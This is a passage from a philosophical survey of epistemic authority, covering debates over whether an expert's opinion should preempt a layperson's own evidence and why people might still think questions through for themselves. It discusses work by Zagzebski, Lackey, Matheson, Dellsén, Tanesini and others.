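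Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that you will have the better record if you follow the authority when she finds the evidence inconclusive. But suppose that a true belief earns 1 point, a false one loses 5, and the authority is 90% sure of each of her answers. She has no reason to suspend judgement on any of them, whereas you have reason to do so whenever you disagree with her. Zagzebski's reply works only if the authority has already taken your evidence into account. In that case, suspending judgement is worthwhile only if a false belief loses more than 9 points, and then you should suspend judgement even when you agree with her. Zagzebski does allow that a person who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

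Keren prefers to defend preemption by considering what trust involves. If a speaker says "trust me" and you believe him, he can hardly complain that you failed to weigh the other evidence. Parents who trust a babysitter do not install hidden cameras as a precaution. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that you can take fewer precautions without giving them all up.

### Authorities who are wrong or dangerous

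It would be dangerous to follow an authority regardless of what she says. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you may conclude that the doctor is no authority, because you are surer that such a dose is wrong than that the doctor knows best about your health. Lackey asks how the advice could strike you as outrageous if the doctor's opinion has replaced everything you believed about safe doses. If you compare what the doctor says with what you already know, you are weighing your own reasons. The same question applies to Zagzebski's discussion of the Catholic Church. A member may conclude that one teaching does not survive her reflection and that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about it, although many such conclusions would weaken her belief in its general authority.

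Lackey also argues that Zagzebski's tests make the beliefs of white supremacists and cult members rational. A woman who grew up in such a group may conscientiously judge that its teachings will survive her reflection, because the group taught her how to reflect. Jäger replies that the group's leaders are not authorities if an authority must actually be better placed to know, but he concedes that this does not help people who have chosen the wrong authority. Weighing the evidence herself does not help the woman much either if all of it comes from the group. But if contrary evidence reaches her, she can use it, whereas preemption would require her to set it aside for as long as she regarded the leaders as authorities.

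In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version of the thesis. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually has reason to think that a better judge has already evaluated her evidence. This undercuts her evidence, so she should no longer rely on it directly. The argument works even if reasons can always be added together, and it explains why she loses nothing by preemption when the authority has already used her evidence.

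Hexsel defends a still narrower version, in which an authority's opinion preempts only evidence that belongs to her field, and only if the layperson has no reason to think she has ignored it. A patient who knows that her medical notes leave out an allergy may therefore use that knowledge. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* discusses experts who say outrageous things, and Jäger reports Grundmann's view that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the field, such as a logical mistake or disagreement among experts. Nobody needs medical training to see that taking four thousand pills an hour, more than one a second, is impossible to keep up.

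Hexsel adapts another argument from Constantin and Grundmann. If a layperson gives her own evidence any weight, her confidence will differ from the expert's. Since she has reason to think the expert's confidence is more accurate, it would be irrational to depart from it. But the expert's opinion may be more accurate than the layperson's unaided opinion and still less accurate than the two combined, as the 95% figure shows. The argument succeeds only if the expert has already used the layperson's evidence. Hexsel thinks a layperson should assume this unless she has reason to think otherwise. Jäger doubts it, and gives the example of the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not tell whether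 the instructor had considered his reasons. The assumption seems safe for evidence from a standard textbook, but much less safe for facts about the layperson's own life.

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* targets the modified versions as well. One of her cases, as Hexsel describes it, is a gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients over thirty years. Suppose such a doctor assures a worried patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Whether it is standard practice is a medical question, so preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that an honest doctor and a doctor who was assaulting her would both say this, so his assurance is no evidence that he is honest. Since she has not learned what he really believes, she may use all her other evidence.

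That answers the objection, but any patient could reason the same way about any doctor, and most patients are right to believe theirs. This patient has reason to doubt her doctor because something about the examination seems wrong, and she may need some medical knowledge to notice it. She therefore has to keep using that knowledge while she decides whether to go on treating him as an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) addresses the more general tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing her on her authority.

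Lackey says we should treat experts as advisers, the way jurors are meant to treat expert witnesses. She thinks laypeople can judge whether an expert explains things clearly, listens well and answers questions, even when they cannot judge who is right. But a persuasive fraud can do all these things too.

According to Jäger, Sarah Wright objects that an authority who accepted the preemption thesis would treat her own belief as replacing everyone else's reasons, and would become closed-minded. Jäger replies that the authority's belief would replace only the reasons of people less well placed than she is, so she could still learn from her equals. He adds that in philosophy, politics and religion she may also learn a good deal from a beginner's naive question. Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) reports that Wright still accepts preemption in some kinds of cases, but concludes that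 nobody should ever believe preemptively.

### Can anyone preempt?

Zagzebski reports that Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, doubts whether preemption is possible. Jäger has a similar doubt. A hiker can decide to believe the botanist, but if she remembers the field guide and still thinks it is good, it is unclear how she could stop it from supporting her belief. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs study. She remarks that if obeying an authority requires preemption, and preemption is impossible, nobody can obey an authority.

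People can do something close to it. The hiker can put the field guide away, stop thinking about the question and be as confident as the botanist. She can do this without knowing or controlling which of her reasons her belief is based on. But this is a policy about when to stop inquiring and how confident to be, and someone who weighs all her reasons may adopt it too.

Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks whether, if the preemption thesis is false, we could still have duties to believe experts without breaking the ordinary rules of evidence or exposing ourselves to abuse. The worked example supports at least a negative duty. If all you know is that the expert is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, you should not believe your own answer when she rejects it. You may follow her or suspend judgement, depending on how bad a mistake would be. This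 duty rests on evidence about the two of you, so it lapses if you learn that she has overlooked something or is lying.

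## When to work a question out yourself anyway

Matheson and Lougheed centered their 2021 collection on the puzzle of why you should think a question through when you could ask someone better placed to answer it. Dellsén makes the puzzle more exact in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*. He asks what epistemic reason you could have to evaluate claims yourself when you can effortlessly look up opinions that you consider at least as reliable as your own.

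In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) asks why novices should think for themselves when they have time to consult experts and know who the experts are. He compares such a novice to an amateur baker who wants a complicated dessert when Martha Stewart is ready to make it. The baker should let her make it if she can, and if she can't, he has no chance of making it himself.

Some philosophers accept that there is no reason to think for yourself in these cases. Dellsén cites Michael Huemer, who argued in 2005 that critical thinking is irresponsible because it is less reliable than alternatives such as asking experts. Dellsén objects that Huemer's view doesn't explain why humans evolved to think things through and to admire others who do. But the habit could have been more useful when experts were scarce than it is now.

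A more obvious reason to work a question out yourself is that it is good practice. Dellsén replies that we still have to explain why the skill is worth having. It seems worth having for the cases Matheson sets aside, in which there is no time to ask, no expert exists or a novice cannot tell who the experts are. Everyone meets such cases, and a person who has never practised on easier questions will handle them badly.

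### Thinking in order to understand

The most popular answer is that you can take knowledge from other people but have to reach understanding yourself. Matheson's example is Dana, a logic student whose professor tells her that De Morgan's rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. One form of the rule says that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". Dana believes him and may know that he is right. Later, after more thought, she sees for herself that the two statements are equivalent. Matheson quotes Zagzebski's remark that "we can only get understanding on our own", although Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can set up the conditions for it. Alison Hills makes a similar claim about morality. She argues that understanding why an act is wrong requires grasping how the reasons make it wrong, not just knowing what the reasons are.

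Dellsén accepts that understanding takes mental work but denies that it takes independent judgement. To understand how COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020, you need some facts, a model that divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and a grasp of how the parts of the model depend on one another. A student could learn this from a teacher he trusts completely, following each step of a derivation without asking whether the teacher is right. He would understand the epidemic while taking the teacher's word that every claim involved was true.

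This is convincing for models, because you can see how a model works without judging whether it is accurate. It is less convincing for Dana, who cannot see why the two forms are equivalent without seeing that they are, and so cannot understand the rule without evaluating it. Understanding therefore gives a student a reason to study epidemiology instead of just asking for the results, but no reason to decide for himself whether the epidemiologists are right.

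Jesús Vega-Encabo also thinks that understanding fails to explain the value of thinking for yourself. Matheson and Lougheed report that he examines several arguments of this kind and finds that none establishes a value beyond that of autonomy in general. He suggests instead that we build and preserve our intellectual identities by thinking for ourselves. A person who took every opinion from someone else might have no outlook of her own, even if all her opinions were true. But a conspiracy theorist can have a distinctive outlook, so Vega-Encabo's suggestion better explains why people care about thinking for themselves than why doing so would improve their beliefs.

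Matheson defends the appeal to understanding by arguing that seeking understanding does not compete with deference. Dana keeps believing her professor while she works on the rule. Matheson opposes *mere* deference, in which a person takes the answer without looking at the reasons. Similarly, a hiker who lets the botanist's opinion replace her own can still learn what makes a plant a gentian.

Knowing the reasons for a belief also helps a person recognise defeaters, as it helped the doctor who had relied on a flawed drug trial. Matheson adds that it helps a person weigh supporting evidence. If Bill believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine and then hears of another study that favours butter, he cannot tell whether to become more confident, because his source may already have taken that study into account.

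Matheson thinks even failed inquiry has benefits. Carl reads a lot of work on climate change but cannot follow the statistics, so he still believes that human activity is changing the climate because climate scientists agree that it is. Pam spends a summer studying personal identity and leans towards a psychological theory, but because philosophers remain deeply divided, Matheson holds that she is not justified in believing it. Both now know the main arguments, and seeing how hard the questions are may also have made them more humble.

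Carl becomes more humble only because he does not let his own reading overrule the scientists. If he had misread the statistics and concluded that the scientists were wrong, the same work would have made him more arrogant and less accurate. Matheson agrees that thinking for yourself can lead you away from the truth, and advises novices to keep deferring while they think questions through.

### Moral questions

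Few people mind taking an archaeologist's word for the age of a pot, but many are uneasy about someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told him so. Fricker (2006) rejects one possible explanation, that nobody is an expert on morality, and holds that the idea of moral expertise makes sense. Zagzebski (2012) defends authority in morality as well as in religion. Sreenivasen (2023) also defends moral deference, and argues that it is easier to defend when we defer to exemplars of a virtue. If you wonder whether a joke was cruel, for example, it seems sensible to ask the kindest person you know.

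On Matheson's account, deferring to experts who are deeply divided means believing none of their answers, so someone who wants an answer will not get one by deferring. He offers the ethics of eating meat as an example of a question on which experts might be divided. But experts are often divided on questions outside morality too, so their division cannot explain why moral deference seems peculiar.

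Sarah McGrath's chapter, as Matheson and Lougheed summarise it, begins with three claims that seem inconsistent: we inherit much of our knowledge in some domains without reflection, often through testimony; moral knowledge requires us to think for ourselves in a way that other knowledge does not; and the standard for knowledge is the same in every domain. McGrath resolves the conflict by arguing that the demand to think for ourselves applies to moral action, not moral knowledge. To act well, a person must act for the features that make the action right, which she cannot do if she unreflectively follows what someone told her.

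McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, says that people absorb substantial moral knowledge from those around them before they can reflect on it. They can know that something is wrong without being able to say why. A plausible example is a child who knows that it is wrong to torment the cat.

McGrath's proposal explains why the pot is different, since nobody has to have a special reason for their belief about its age. But the proposal may require less independent thought than it seems to. Suppose the friend says that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on farms. The man had never considered this, but he takes her word for it, finds that he cares about the animals and stops eating meat for their sake. If she is right, he is acting on the feature that makes his action right, and he learned about it from her. Hills would probably want him to see for himself how the suffering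 bears on what he should do, but he has no reason to keep eating meat until he does.

### Thinking for other people's benefit

John Stuart Mill held that rational inquiry requires us to test our views against those of people who disagree. Foley took Mill to mean that disagreement leads people to gather more evidence and so helps them reach the truth in the long run. If that is right, thinking for yourself might benefit you indirectly, by preserving disagreement.

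Dellsén has two objections. The first is that independent thinking need not produce more disagreement. A community can be evenly split with only two independent thinkers, if they disagree and everyone else copies one or the other. The second is that disagreement need not help. In late nineteenth-century Germany, the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering argued over human vision, including whether the eye has three or four kinds of colour receptor. Dellsén, drawing on the historian Steven Turner, says they ignored compromise theories and kept the dispute going into the 1920s. This dispute shows that disagreement is not always useful, but it may still often be. Dellsén himself cites a case study in which a dispute over how to classify the early human species *Homo floresiensis* led to more evidence.

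Dellsén argues that experts should think for themselves because this makes their agreement more reliable, and everyone else depends on that agreement. About 97% of climate scientists accept that human activity is warming the planet. Dellsén points out that if nearly all of them had copied a small group of powerful colleagues, the public would have no more reason to believe the claim than if only that small group had made it. The agreement is impressive because thousands of scientists have evaluated the claim, often using different kinds of evidence.

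Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 84% of the time if they judge independently, but only 70% if four of them copy the fifth. The difference is larger when all five agree, because independent judges are then right about 99% of the time and the copying group is still right only 70%.

A judge can help the group in this way even if she is less reliable than the colleague she could have copied. If five judges decide independently and each is right 61% of the time, their majority vote is right about 70% of the time, the same as if all five had followed a judge who is right 70% of the time.

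The example also shows why Dellsén calls his answer altruistic. Each of the original judges would be right more often if she believed whatever the majority concluded, but if they all waited for a majority before judging, there would be no majority to follow. But a judge can cast her own vote and then believe the majority. This fits a proposal Matheson and Lougheed attribute to Dellsén, that the ideal of autonomy applies more to what a person *accepts*, or treats as true, than to what she believes. A scientist can report her own assessment of the data and still expect her colleagues' overall view to be more accurate.

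Dellsén restricts his answer to people whom others might consult on the subject. His earlier paper *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* makes the same restriction, defending independent thinking as an ideal for experts. The arithmetic partly supports him. If five independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority will be right about 32% of the time. So on technical questions that tend to mislead laypeople, the majority of their independent opinions could be less reliable than any one of them. But jurors and voters are mostly laypeople, and we count their opinions. If they are right more than half the time, the group gains from their independence too.

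### Confidence and standing

In his chapter, Sanford Goldberg examines and, according to Matheson and Lougheed, rejects the idea that thinking for yourself earns you a right to be confident. Other people legitimately expect certain things of us as inquirers, and we can fail to meet those expectations without knowing it. A doctor might reason carefully from everything she knows about a drug but not have read last month's safety notice, which her patients and colleagues reasonably expect her to have read. She has relied on her own judgement and can explain every step, but she has no right to be confident about the dose. Self-reliance is therefore not enough to earn that right, though deference may do no better, since a doctor who trusted an out-of-date colleague would be in the same position.

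Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, connects autonomy with a person's standing among others. She takes an autonomous person to be answerable for her beliefs, meaning that she can assess the reasons for and against them. Such a person can trust others as long as she is able to consider reasons not to trust them. A follower whose guru has indoctrinated him may be able to recite reasons for trusting the guru, but he is not autonomous, because he can no longer entertain the possibility of not trusting the guru.

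Answerable people can still reason badly, so Tanesini asks what this kind of autonomy is good for. She answers that it qualifies a person to be an informant. If a student arrives late and covered in sweat, his teacher can infer that he has been running, but he is only a source of information, because he has not told her anything. An informant gives her word and takes responsibility for having reasons, and she can do this only if her listeners accept that she is able to.

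Oppression can deprive people of this standing. Tanesini uses an example from Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice*, in which Marge Sherwood says that Ripley has killed her boyfriend and the boyfriend's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He both underestimates her reliability and treats her as someone who cannot tell a reason from a hunch. Tanesini adds that people often treated this way may lose trust in their own judgement and stop forming reasons of their own, while privileged people may become too sure of themselves. In another chapter, Javier González de Prado similarly describes gaslighting as misleading someone into doubts that cut her off from reasons she has.

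Marge's case is a better guide to how we should treat other people than to when we should think for ourselves, because she already had reasons and more thinking would not have made the father listen. But Tanesini's account gives everyone a reason to keep the ability to evaluate their beliefs. Keeping that ability takes some practice, but people can get it without working out every question an expert could answer for them.

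### What replaces self-reliance as the ideal

Most of these answers recommend thinking for yourself sometimes and about some things. That is much less than self-reliance, which several contributors to the collection propose replacing with a different ideal.

Catherine Elgin understands autonomy as self-governance, which she treats as a joint activity. As Matheson and Lougheed explain, she holds that autonomous people collectively certify the norms they reason by, justifying them to the other members of their epistemic community. For example, chemists who insist on repeating an experiment before they trust it follow a rule they can defend to one another. Elgin has since developed this view in a 2025 book. The MIT Press Podcast's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology"* (2026) describes a model in which individuals use their community's standards to correct themselves and contribute to those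 standards in turn. The obvious worry is that a cult could also certify its own norms this way. Elgin defends her account against the charge of relativism, but any such defence must explain what is wrong with the cult's norms when every member endorses them.

In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson makes a similar complaint about two other accounts. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood say that an autonomous person follows guidance she has made her own. Matheson answers with Marina Oshana's example of Harriet, who is happy to be subservient to her husband because society has taught her that she is inferior. Harriet has made the guidance her own, but she is not autonomous. Matheson also argues, against Zagzebski, that conscientiousness is not enough, because a person who does her best may still manage her intellectual life badly.

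His own account describes a virtue that lies between two extremes. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything, and the Codependent defers even about whom to defer to. A person with the virtue is disposed to judge well how and when to rely on her own thinking or on other people's, to conduct her inquiries accordingly, and to do so because she loves the truth. (Matheson distinguishes this virtue from a right to inquire without interference, which is what is at stake in the volume's essays on paternalism by Robert Mark Simpson, Robin McKenna and Liz Jackson.)

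This account gives little guidance until we know what good judgement consists in. Matheson lists reasons on each side but says their weight depends on the case. His examples are more helpful. If his partner says she has already fed the dogs, it would be wrong to withhold belief until he has checked the bowls. If a credible colleague says a co-worker harassed her, he would wrong her by giving equal weight to his own pleasant dealings with the man. But a patient considering a serious operation can believe her doctor and still reasonably seek a second opinion, because so much depends on the answer.

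Heather Battaly thinks we need two traits where Matheson proposes one. She defines intellectual autonomy as a disposition to think for yourself and intellectual interdependence as a disposition to think with others. Each is a virtue only when good judgement and proper motives guide it. She separates them because someone can have too much of one without having too little of the other. For example, someone who firmly believes there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe is thinking for herself too much, but she is not consulting others too little, since nobody else knows either.

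Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that interdependence is enough, without a separate virtue of intellectual autonomy. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and explain that it often requires respectful listening. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name for a virtue that people mostly exercise by thinking with others or deferring to them. He also thinks the name does harm. When conspiracy theorists tell people to do their own research, critics usually mock the theorists for not having done any, which leaves the ideal of thinking for oneself unchallenged.

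Battaly's example does not clearly require two traits. Someone good at thinking with others would notice that nobody knows whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, and so would suspend judgement. Levy's proposed term, "interdependence", would make the virtue harder to mistake for self-reliance, but could make it easier to mistake for dependence on others. Dellsén's experts serve the public by *not* adopting their colleagues' conclusions, and "interdependence" does not describe that well.

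In her chapter in the collection, Fricker keeps the word "self-governance" and argues that it does not conflict with trust. As Matheson and Lougheed summarise her, a self-governing person forms her beliefs in accordance with suitable evidence. Evidence that a speaker is trustworthy can be suitable evidence for what the speaker says, so a person who trusts on that basis still governs herself. This fits Fricker's rule for accepting testimony and shares its difficulty with beliefs we took on trust as children. But a person could govern herself in Fricker's sense and still take an expert's word on every question she ever asked, so her reasons for working any of them out must come from elsewhere, such as a wish to understand or other people's need for her independent opinion.
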